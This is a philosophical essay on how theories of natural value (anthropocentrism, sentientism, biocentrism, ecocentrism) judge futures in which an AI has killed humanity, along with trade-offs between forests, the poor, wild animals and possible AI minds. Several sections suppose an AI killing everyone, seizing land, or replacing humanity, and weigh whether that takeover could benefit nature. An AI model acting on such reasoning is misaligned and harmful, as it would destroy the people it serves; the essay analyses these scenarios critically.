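Someone who thinks the last man does something terrible can still deny that the trees have value. Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, describes a rich man who bought a house with flower beds and a huge old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asks, "What sort of person would do a thing like that?" instead of trying to prove that the act was wrong. He compares the man to a grandson who has waited for his inheritance and secretly spits on his grandmother's grave. The grandson may harm nobody and violate nobody's rights, but we still think worse of him.

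Hill suggests that people who are indifferent to nature often lack humility, or the habit of cherishing what has enriched their lives. On this view, Routley's last man may be arrogant or ungrateful even if the trees are worth nothing in themselves. In *Finding Value in Nature*, Hill (2006) later argued that valuing nature properly is part of a broader virtue, the appreciation of the good, and that we can explain this without a theory of intrinsic value.

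Immanuel Kant had also condemned cruelty to animals for what it does to a person's character. He thought that someone who was cruel to a dog might become crueller to people, but this reason does not apply to the last man, who will never meet another person.

The philosopher Holmes Rolston objects to explanations based on virtue because, on his view, we must recognise that natural things are valuable before we can say why respecting them is a virtue. A defender could answer that caring about nature makes a person's own life better. Altshuler thinks this is hard to show. A city dweller who starts to care about rainforests in Brazil may only have more to worry about, and the last man has little life left to improve.

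We can test Hill's explanation by taking the man out of the story. Suppose an asteroid destroys the last forest on an Earth without people. An asteroid has no character, so anyone who still thinks the world has lost something must think the forest or its animals had value themselves. A superintelligence that cleared the forest would be a harder case because nobody knows whether an AI could be arrogant or ungrateful. If it could not be either, Hill's explanation would give us no reason to regret what the AI did to forests after people were gone.

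### "Good riddance"

If nature has its own value and people keep damaging it, human extinction can look like an improvement. In *Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1986) wrote that our extinction would benefit the rest of life on Earth. He thought that if we spoke for the true interest of other life, we would most likely greet the end of the human epoch with a hearty "Good riddance!" He expected that no one would destroy habitats to build houses and airports, living communities would gradually return to health, and the lakes and oceans would slowly become clean.

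The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children until nobody is left. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, has argued for killing everyone.

These arguments involve three claims, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the next:

- Human extinction would be better for other species.
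- It would make the world better overall.
- It would be permissible to bring it about.

A rich woman's death may be better for her heirs without making the world better. Even if it did, her heirs would not be allowed to kill her.

Taylor's remark supports only the claim about other species, and even that claim has exceptions. Cattle, sheep and dogs depend on people, and so do the frogs and fireflies of Japan's rice paddies. Anyone arguing that the world would be better overall must also weigh what people would lose against the gains to wildlife. A strong anthropocentrist would not count those gains at all. On Taylor's own theory, people have as much worth as any other organism, so he could not treat killing them as harmless.

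In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), the philosopher Todd May suggests that our extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He compares humanity to King Lear, who does wrong but still has our sympathy. People harm other animals by changing the climate, moving into their habitats, and breeding millions of them for miserable lives on factory farms. But people also bring art, science and a sense of wonder into the world, which would disappear with us.

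To weigh art and science against the suffering we cause animals, May asks how many people we would kill to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that one innocent person would be too many. Few of us would save the paintings in the Louvre from a bomb if it meant leaving several visitors to die. May infers that art and science cannot make up for the suffering we cause animals unless animals matter enormously less than people.

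Refusing to kill someone for the sake of *Hamlet* suggests that a play weighs little against a life. But extinction would also prevent all future human lives, which the comparison does not weigh against the suffering of animals. According to *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, Ian James Kidd's review in Daily Philosophy, May's later book *Should We Go Extinct?* does count future human happiness, and May ends up ambivalent. May thinks the world might be better off without us if we cannot learn to live in a morally more sensitive way.

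May does not conclude that people should die now, because those who are alive have much to lose, while those who are never born lose nothing. In the book he also considers a much smaller human population as an alternative to extinction. He rules out nuclear war as a means of extinction because it would harm the animals that extinction was supposed to help. Kidd asks whether we should instead stay and repair some of the damage.

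### Dying out and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process in which humanity dies out, and being extinct, the state that follows. People often conflate the two, but someone may fear the process without fearing the state, just as they may fear a painful death without fearing being dead.

Torres doubts that AI will kill everyone, but uses the distinction to sort what philosophers would say if a superintelligence did. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for people to suffer or die early. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be bad, good or neither.

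Equivalence views, including Torres's own, hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On these views, if an AI killed all 8 billion people, that would be about 1% worse than if it killed 99% of them, because 80 million more people would die.

Further-loss views add everything that the world would then go without, such as happy lives, art, science and moral choice. Carl Sagan estimated how many lives this might involve. If about 5 billion people lived at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasted another 10 million years, the total would be:

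5 billion × (10 million ÷ 100) = 500 trillion people

On such views, the death of the last 1% of people could matter far more than the death of the other 99%. Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children, even though nobody would have to suffer.

Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue existing. Some are concerned about human suffering and others about the damage to nature. Most still condemn killing people.

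The differences are clearest if an AI could end humanity in two ways. It might convince everyone, with honest arguments, to have no children, so that humanity faded away over about 120 years. Or it might attack and kill everyone:

| View | Everyone freely chooses to have no children | The AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths |
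| Further-loss | Very bad, because of what the world loses | Even worse, because people also suffer and die early |
| Pro-extinctionist | An improvement | Terrible while it happens, then an improvement |

For some supporters of further-loss views, the answer also depends on who counts as human. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. By that definition, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed every person, though the killing would still be a catastrophe.

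These positions concern the loss of people, so they leave open whether the loss of nature would matter. Someone could hold an equivalence view about people and also be an ecocentrist. If everyone chose to have no children, this person would not think human extinction was bad, but would still object if the AI then cleared the forests.

### The damage an AI would do instead

Environmental pro-extinctionists count the end of human damage as a gain. This is reasonable if people simply disappear. If an AI replaces them, its own damage must come off the total:

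gain for nature = human damage that stops − AI damage that starts

Some of the harms on May's list would end whatever else the AI did, since it would have no reason to run factory farms. But it might take over habitats and change the climate even faster than people have.

The share of plant growth that people take gives a rough idea of the turning point. People now take about 19% of potential growth on land. Suppose an AI ran entirely on solar farms like today's, that it built them on land of average fertility, and that nothing grew there afterwards. It would take as much as people do when the farms covered 19% of the land:

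0.19 × 132 million km² = 25 million km²

25 million km² × 10 watts per m² = 250 terawatts

This is about 14 times today's total energy use, or fewer than four doublings. If the machines started at today's level and doubled their energy use every year, nature would be better off than under people for less than four years, and worse off after that. Building in deserts would delay the turning point, while mines, roads and pollution would make it come sooner.

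An AI that persuaded people to have no children and then switched itself off would easily pass this test, but one that aimed to take the world's land for itself would fail, even if it treated people gently.

### What each theory says about the two futures

Suppose, then, that an AI has killed everyone. Each theory of value gives a verdict on what is left:

| Theory | If nature survives | If the AI destroys nature too |
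|---|---|---|
| Strong anthropocentrism | Everything of value is gone | The same |
| Sentientism | Any value is in the lives of the animals | Nothing of value remains, unless the machines can feel |
| Biocentrism | Most living things remain, and there may soon be more of them | Almost everything of value is gone |
| Ecocentrism | Species and ecosystems remain, and many do better than before | Almost everything of value is gone |

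Strong anthropocentrism has the oddest implications, because on this view it doesn't matter whether an AI that has killed everyone goes on to kill the whales. An anthropocentrist could soften this by counting the wishes of people alive now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. If it is good for people when such wishes come true after their deaths, the whales' survival would have some value on a human-centred view too.

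A sentientist could regard the surviving forests as a great good or a continuing harm, depending on how much wild animals suffer. A sentientist would also have to consider any machines that could feel. If those machines enjoyed their existence, a sentientist might see value in a planet covered with computers, while an ecocentrist would see only a ruined biosphere.

Biocentrists and ecocentrists have the most to gain if nature survives and the most to lose if it does not. Suppose an ecocentrist measured nature only by the share of plant growth left for other organisms, now about 81%, and ignored the deaths of people entirely. If an AI killed everyone and left nature alone, that share would rise by at most 19 percentage points. If it destroyed nature as well, the share would fall by 81 points. With p as the chance that nature survives, the AI takeover would be good for nature on average only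 if:

p × 19 > (1 − p) × 81

p > 0.81

The chance would therefore have to be above 81%, far higher than Owen Cotton-Barratt's estimate of about 1%.

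## How to weigh nature against people, animals and machines

Someone who thinks a forest matters for its own sake must still decide how much it matters when saving it would cost people something.

Suppose an automated economy could end extreme poverty for 500 million people by clearing a rainforest of a million square kilometres for farms, mines and power plants. Nobody lives in the forest, but 50,000 species live nowhere else. For now, suppose the only alternative is to leave the forest alone and wait 20 years for slower growth to end the poverty. This example, with made-up numbers, helps to compare four ways of deciding.

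### Four ways of deciding

One way is to put everything on a single scale and choose the larger total. Let each year that one person spends out of poverty count as one point, and each year that one species survives count as s points. Over a single year, clearing the forest is better if:

500 million > 50,000 × s

s < 10,000

But clearing the forest saves people only 20 years of poverty, while a species often lasts a million years or more. Over the whole period, clearing is better if:

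20 × 500 million > 1,000,000 × 50,000 × s

s < 0.2

Two people can use the scale to find exactly what they disagree about, but they cannot use it to determine s or how much weight to give years in the distant future.

*Towards Welfare Biology*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), defends a single scale for welfare, which it defines as enjoyment minus suffering. Ng thinks different kinds of feeling can share a scale because the differences that matter are in quantities such as intensity and duration. If a beautiful view and a cup of tea gave him equally strong feelings, with the same side effects, he would not mind which he had. A species itself has zero value on this scale because it feels nothing, though the animals in a forest still count.

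Giving people strict priority is simpler. Nature then counts only when people's interests don't settle the matter, so the robots should clear the forest. They should also clear it to give everyone a slightly larger house. J. Baird Callicott's *The land ethic* summarises a more moderate ranking by Kristin Shrader-Frechette, which puts strong human rights first, duties to the environment second and weak human interests last. If freedom from hunger is a strong right, people may clear the forest to secure it, but not for larger houses.

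A threshold sets a minimum below which nature may not fall and lets people make trade-offs above it. If 80% of the forest must remain, the robots can clear a fifth and end some of the poverty. Thresholds are most useful against repeated small losses. If ten projects each clear a tenth of the forest that is left, the share still standing is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

Each project might look reasonable alone, but together they destroy almost two-thirds of the forest. Choosing the minimum area of forest to keep is hard. Ecologists might find the point at which a shrinking forest makes too little rain to sustain itself, but they cannot say how large a safety margin is worth keeping when people are hungry.

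The fourth way is to accept that human welfare and the value of nature can't be measured on the same scale, and to use judgement. Suppose you cannot decide whether to clear the forest. If the two options were exactly equal, lifting one more person out of poverty would be enough to decide between them. Most people would still be undecided, which suggests that the options are hard to compare rather than equal. You could still reject a plan if another helped as many people and destroyed less forest. Otherwise, you would have to consider how urgent the need was and whether anything could replace what was lost. Sensible people could reach opposite conclusions, and the method would be hard to turn into an instruction for an AI.

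### Callicott's holism and "environmental fascism"

The best-known dispute about such conflicts began with Aldo Leopold's rule about preserving the biotic community. *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (Callicott, 1980) treats the good of that community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong. On this view, hunters may have a duty to shoot white-tailed deer where there are so many that they damage the land, and honeybees deserve more attention than rabbits because ecosystems depend on them more.

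Callicott applied the same standard to people. The world had more than four billion people when he suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. He compared the theory to Plato's *Republic*, in which the good of the state overrides the happiness of individuals. By this standard, we should keep the rainforest no matter how many people remain poor.

Critics objected that the theory would justify atrocities. In 1983 the philosopher Tom Regan called it "environmental fascism" because it allowed people to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. William Aiken wrote that it implied a duty to eliminate 90% of humanity.

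In *The land ethic*, Callicott agrees that a theory with these implications would be monstrous, but denies that Leopold's has them. He argues that duties to the biotic community add to older duties and do not replace them, just as becoming a citizen doesn't cancel a person's duties to their parents. When duties conflict, he uses two rules:

- Duties to older and closer communities come before duties to newer and more distant ones.
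- Duties that protect stronger interests come before duties that protect weaker ones, even if this reverses the first rule.

Parents may therefore put their own children first, but they should not buy them luxuries while other children nearby lack food. Callicott also applies the rules to old forests in the American Northwest, where logging threatened the spotted owl. The first rule favours the loggers, because they belong to the human community. The second reverses this and favours the owl, because it faces extinction while the loggers face a loss of income that others can compensate. If the choice were between killing the trees and killing the loggers, Callicott would save the loggers.

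The revision answers the charge of fascism, but it is less helpful with the rainforest, where hungry people and species facing extinction both have a great deal at stake. If their interests are equally strong, the first rule favours the people. If the species have the stronger interest, the forest stays. But it is unclear how to compare a species' interest with a child's, or whether a species has interests at all. Callicott uses the word "interests" only for lack of a better one.

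Callicott's early theory was also hostile to the animal movement. In 1980 he wrote that a herd of cattle could be as ruinous to a landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. Dale Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, argued that the two movements belong together and have many of the same enemies. Callicott replied that he had called for an alliance himself ten years earlier. The two movements could agree to oppose clearing the rainforest for cattle ranches, for example, though they might still disagree about shooting deer.

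### Taylor's priority principles

Paul Taylor, whose biocentrism gives every organism equal worth, had a different problem. If a person and a cabbage have the same worth, it is hard to see how anyone may eat. In *Respect for Nature*, he proposed five principles for conflicts between people and other living things:

- Self-defence: people may kill organisms that threaten their lives or health, if they have no other way to protect themselves.
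- Proportionality: people may not kill wild creatures for trivial purposes that show contempt for them, such as ivory ornaments.
- Minimum wrong: people may pursue some important but non-essential projects, such as building a museum, if they choose the way that harms the fewest living things.
- Distributive justice: when both sides need something to survive, they should get fair shares.
- Restitutive justice: people who harm other living things should make up for it, for example by restoring habitat.

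People's need for food and a tree's need for its place in the forest are both basic, so Taylor's fourth principle suggests sharing the land, perhaps by clearing part of it and permanently protecting the rest. The fifth would require the economy to restore forest elsewhere. But the principles do not define a fair share. Dividing the land strictly by number of organisms would leave almost nothing for people, since even a small patch of forest contains more plants and insects than a city has people.

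### Feeding people or saving nature

Rolston (1996), in *Feeding People versus Saving Nature?*, argues that people should sometimes save nature even if others go hungry or die as a result. His example is the black rhinoceros in Africa, whose numbers had fallen from 65,000 to 2,500 in 20 years, mainly because of poaching. Zimbabwe had a policy of shooting poachers to kill, and more than 150 had died.

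The example shows that a government put rhinos before some people, but not that it was right to do so. Rolston also points out that societies already put many worthwhile things before feeding the hungry and use borders to keep poor people out. A critic can answer that those choices may be wrong too. Rolston claims that if we had to end poverty first, we would never do anything else of value. *Feeding People versus Saving Nature*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, makes the related objection that poverty won't necessarily continue forever just because it has always existed.

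Rolston's better argument is that nearly everyone would have enough if people shared the produce of existing farmland justly, so people should tax the wealthy before they clear more wild land. The philosopher Robin Attfield (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, agrees that development is wrong where it cannot be sustainable. But he thinks genuine development will seldom conflict with saving nature, and he finds Rolston's case for letting people starve inconclusive at best. Andrew Brennan also argued that people can avoid such trade-offs.

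In *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics*, Rolston replied with the example of Royal Chitwan National Park in Nepal, where he thinks protecting tigers should come before some of the development that poor people nearby want. This is easier to defend than his original claim, because giving up some development is different from starving.

In a rich automated economy, the choice between forests and food would be even easier to avoid. Giving 500 million people $1,000 a year each would cost $500 billion, less than 0.5% of what the world produces now. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think the first stage of AI-driven industrial growth could raise output tenfold, which would bring the cost below 0.05%. People would then probably not need to clear the rainforest to end poverty. All four methods could support sharing the new wealth instead, though strict priority for persons would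 still allow people to clear the forest for some smaller benefit.

### Norton's convergence

The philosopher Bryan Norton has argued that people often don't need to settle what nature is worth in itself. According to his convergence hypothesis, policies that serve the full range of human interests over the long run will usually be the same as policies that protect nature for its own sake. A government that protects a mangrove swamp to shelter villages from storms also saves the fish and birds that live there.

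The hypothesis has always had exceptions, such as a deep-sea snail that nobody would miss. Machines could create many more. Suppose a hectare of forest is worth $500 a year to people, of which $400 is for clean water and flood control and $100 is for the pleasure of knowing and visiting it. Clearing it would earn $300 a year, so people keep it. Then machines become able to provide the water and flood control for $50 a year. The forest now saves people only $50, so with the $100 of pleasure it is worth $150. That is less than the $300 from clearing it, so people have a reason to clear it.

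Norton could reply that human interests go far beyond water and flood control. He thinks contact with nature can change what people want and make them less materialistic. A filtration plant can't do that, and people with more free time might value wild places more. So convergence could still hold in an AI-run economy if people kept enough control to act on these interests. If people were gone, convergence would depend on machines' interests, and machines might not care about wild places at all.

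### Wild animals' suffering

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a living forest is good for the animals in it. Ng doubts this because most wild animals die young. A bullfrog lays 6,000–20,000 eggs at a time, and a scallop about two million. If the population is stable, on average only about one daughter per mother survives to reproduce. The others starve or get eaten, mostly before they can mate. Ng thinks these short lives probably contain more suffering than enjoyment. The philosopher Oscar Horta makes a similar argument and thinks people should help wild animals when they can do so safely.

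*Net-negative lives* (2023), by Wild Animal Initiative, an organisation that studies wild animals' welfare, defines a net-negative life as one the animal would rather not have lived, because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. If most wild lives are net-negative, saving habitat can do animals more harm than good.

If people and animals are weighed on a single scale, the value of the animals' lives could decide whether the rainforest should be cleared. Suppose it contains a trillion animals that can feel, most of them insects, and the average animal's life is worth 0.001 points a year. Together their lives are worth a billion points a year, twice what 500 million people would gain from clearing the forest. If the average is −0.001, ending these lives is a second reason to clear it. A sentientist might have to change their mind about clearing the forest if the average turned out to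 be negative, but an ecocentrist would not.

Ng also had a mathematical argument that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In his model, success has to feel sufficiently better than failure for animals to try to survive and mate. Feelings use energy, so evolution favours the cheapest way to produce this difference. If n animals fail for every one that succeeds, the cheapest combination satisfies:

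n × E′ = S′

Here E′ is the extra enjoyment one more unit of energy would give a successful animal, and S′ is the extra suffering it would give a failing one. When failure is common, animals use less energy if each failure hurts less and each success feels better. Ng concluded that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this conclusion was a mistake. Suppose enjoyment and suffering both rise with energy to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. The model then gives:

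total suffering ÷ total enjoyment = n^((1 − 2a) ÷ (1 − a))

If 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds, the results are:

| Power a | Suffering per failure ÷ enjoyment per success | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/10,000 |

Nobody has measured *a*, so we cannot tell from the model which total is larger. Groff and Ng conclude that people writing about wild animals should be somewhat less pessimistic. Many young animals also live so briefly that they may have little time to suffer. But the correction does not show that most wild lives are good.

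Molly Gardner (2022), in *Suffering and Meaning in the Lives of Wild Animals*, argues that wild animals' lives can have meaning, which can offset some of their suffering. If she is right, the case for reducing their numbers is weaker. Her argument is easier to accept for a wolf raising pups than for a scallop that dies on its first day. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, accept that Ng's original models had problems but support his call to study wild animal welfare. They think researchers can study it with the methods already used for other animals.

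Some writers have used wild animals' suffering to justify destroying habitat, but Ng favours "extreme caution" about disturbing the biosphere. He prefers to begin with cheap improvements for farm animals, such as giving crowded chickens and pigs 50% more space. In the long run, he thinks science might reduce suffering in the wild by lowering birth rates. Suppose an animal that survives to breed has a life worth 2 points, and one that dies early has a life worth −1:

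- If each parent has ten young and three survive: 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1
- If each parent has five young and two survive: 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1

In some population models, lower birth rates do not reduce the number of animals in the long run. So an AI that cared about wild animals might be able to help them without clearing the forest, though it would have to interfere with almost every species there.

### The interests of AIs

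AIs may also have interests, if they can feel or if things can go well or badly for them in some other way. Nobody knows whether present systems have interests, or how to tell. If they do, people may already have duties not to mistreat them, but these duties would require little extra land because the AIs already have computers to run on.

The larger conflict is with AIs that people could create. A solar farm needs about 100 square metres to power one processor, so the cleared rainforest could power 10 billion processors. If a mind as capable as a person's needed eight processors, that would be enough for 1.25 billion minds. If a year of each mind's life were as good as a year out of poverty is for a person, the minds would be worth 1.25 billion points a year on a single scale. The robots would then have a stronger reason to clear the forest for AIs than for the poor.

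However, the poor people already exist, unlike these AIs. Many philosophers think helping someone who exists matters more than creating someone new, because nobody suffers from never being created.

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should gradually replace humanity with artificial beings once we can give them much better lives than our own. His argument has four main steps:

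1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every quality that makes human lives valuable.
2. We will be able to make them without many of our weaknesses, such as cruelty and ageing.
3. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations if this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that people use could support better lives if artificial beings used them instead.

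Shiller supports the third step by comparing it with climate change. It would be wrong to warm the planet for our own profit, even if the people who suffered later owed their existence to that choice. He thinks it is hard to accept a duty to avoid making the future worse while denying any reason to make it better. The replacement would be voluntary, and the human population would shrink over generations without any killing. He does not claim that anyone has a strict duty to take part.

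Shiller answers three objections. The first is that human weaknesses make life richer, since overcoming difficulties gives it meaning. He replies that designers could give artificial beings the most useful difficulties, and that nobody thinks cancer is good for us. The second is that we could improve people instead. He thinks starting afresh would probably be easier, and that improved people would still need a lot of farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied, and that a small number of people could remain.

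Shiller's proposal could be very good or very bad for nature. He suggests that the new beings could use part of the Earth and let the rest return to its natural state. But he says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings. This would end the suffering of wild animals, but also destroy most of what biocentrists and ecocentrists want to save.

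The first two steps are the easiest to doubt, because they depend on designers being able to create conscious minds and choose their traits. Shiller admits that we may never know whether an artificial mind is conscious. If we replaced happy people with machines that only appeared happy, the Earth could lose all its human welfare without gaining any from the machines.

In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online resource for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds that run on computers and want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with happy minds. Soares imagines an AI that destroys the biosphere and builds galaxies full of elaborate puppet shows with nobody to watch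 them.

Someone who cares about all minds therefore need not welcome whatever AI comes next, because an AI that allowed no other minds to exist would leave a future with very little for them to value. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than the evidence allows about what a superintelligence would want, but their argument holds even if that future is only a serious risk. Shiller's designers, by contrast, would know what kind of minds they were making before humanity stepped aside.

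### Uncertainty and irreversible loss

People have to act before they settle these questions. One approach is to consider how likely each view is and how much would be at stake if it were true. In the rainforest case, clearing was better over the whole period only if s was below 0.2. Suppose you are 90% sure that species have no value of their own, but think there is a 10% chance that s is 10. The average is:

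0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

This is five times the limit, so by this method you should keep the forest even though you think its species probably have no value of their own. But the method can also let a tiny chance of an enormous value outweigh everything else. Someone could use it to justify giving the Earth to nematodes, or to computers that almost certainly feel nothing. It also assumes that the theories' values can be measured on one scale, which people who rely on judgement deny.

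A loss that nobody can reverse deserves extra weight, because waiting leaves time to learn. Suppose clearing the forest now is worth 120 points. The forest is worth either 200 points or 20, with equal chances, so its average value is 110 and clearing looks slightly better. If people wait ten years, they will know the forest's value, but clearing it will be worth only 100. They would then keep a forest worth 200 and clear one worth 20:

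0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

Waiting is therefore better than clearing the forest now. If people learned nothing in the ten years, waiting would be worse, because they would have to choose between keeping a forest worth 110 on average and clearing it for 100.

The same reasoning is a strong objection to replacing humanity quickly. People can put off creating artificial minds and still create them later, but nobody can bring back humanity's last generation. An AI could make extinction partly reversible by storing seeds and genomes. These would not preserve what animals learn from each other, such as where to find water, which young elephants learn from their elders.

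Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Children could die of hunger during the ten years, and wild animals may suffer. Keeping the forest while people learn more is much easier to justify if the automated economy feeds the 500 million people from existing farmland during the delay.
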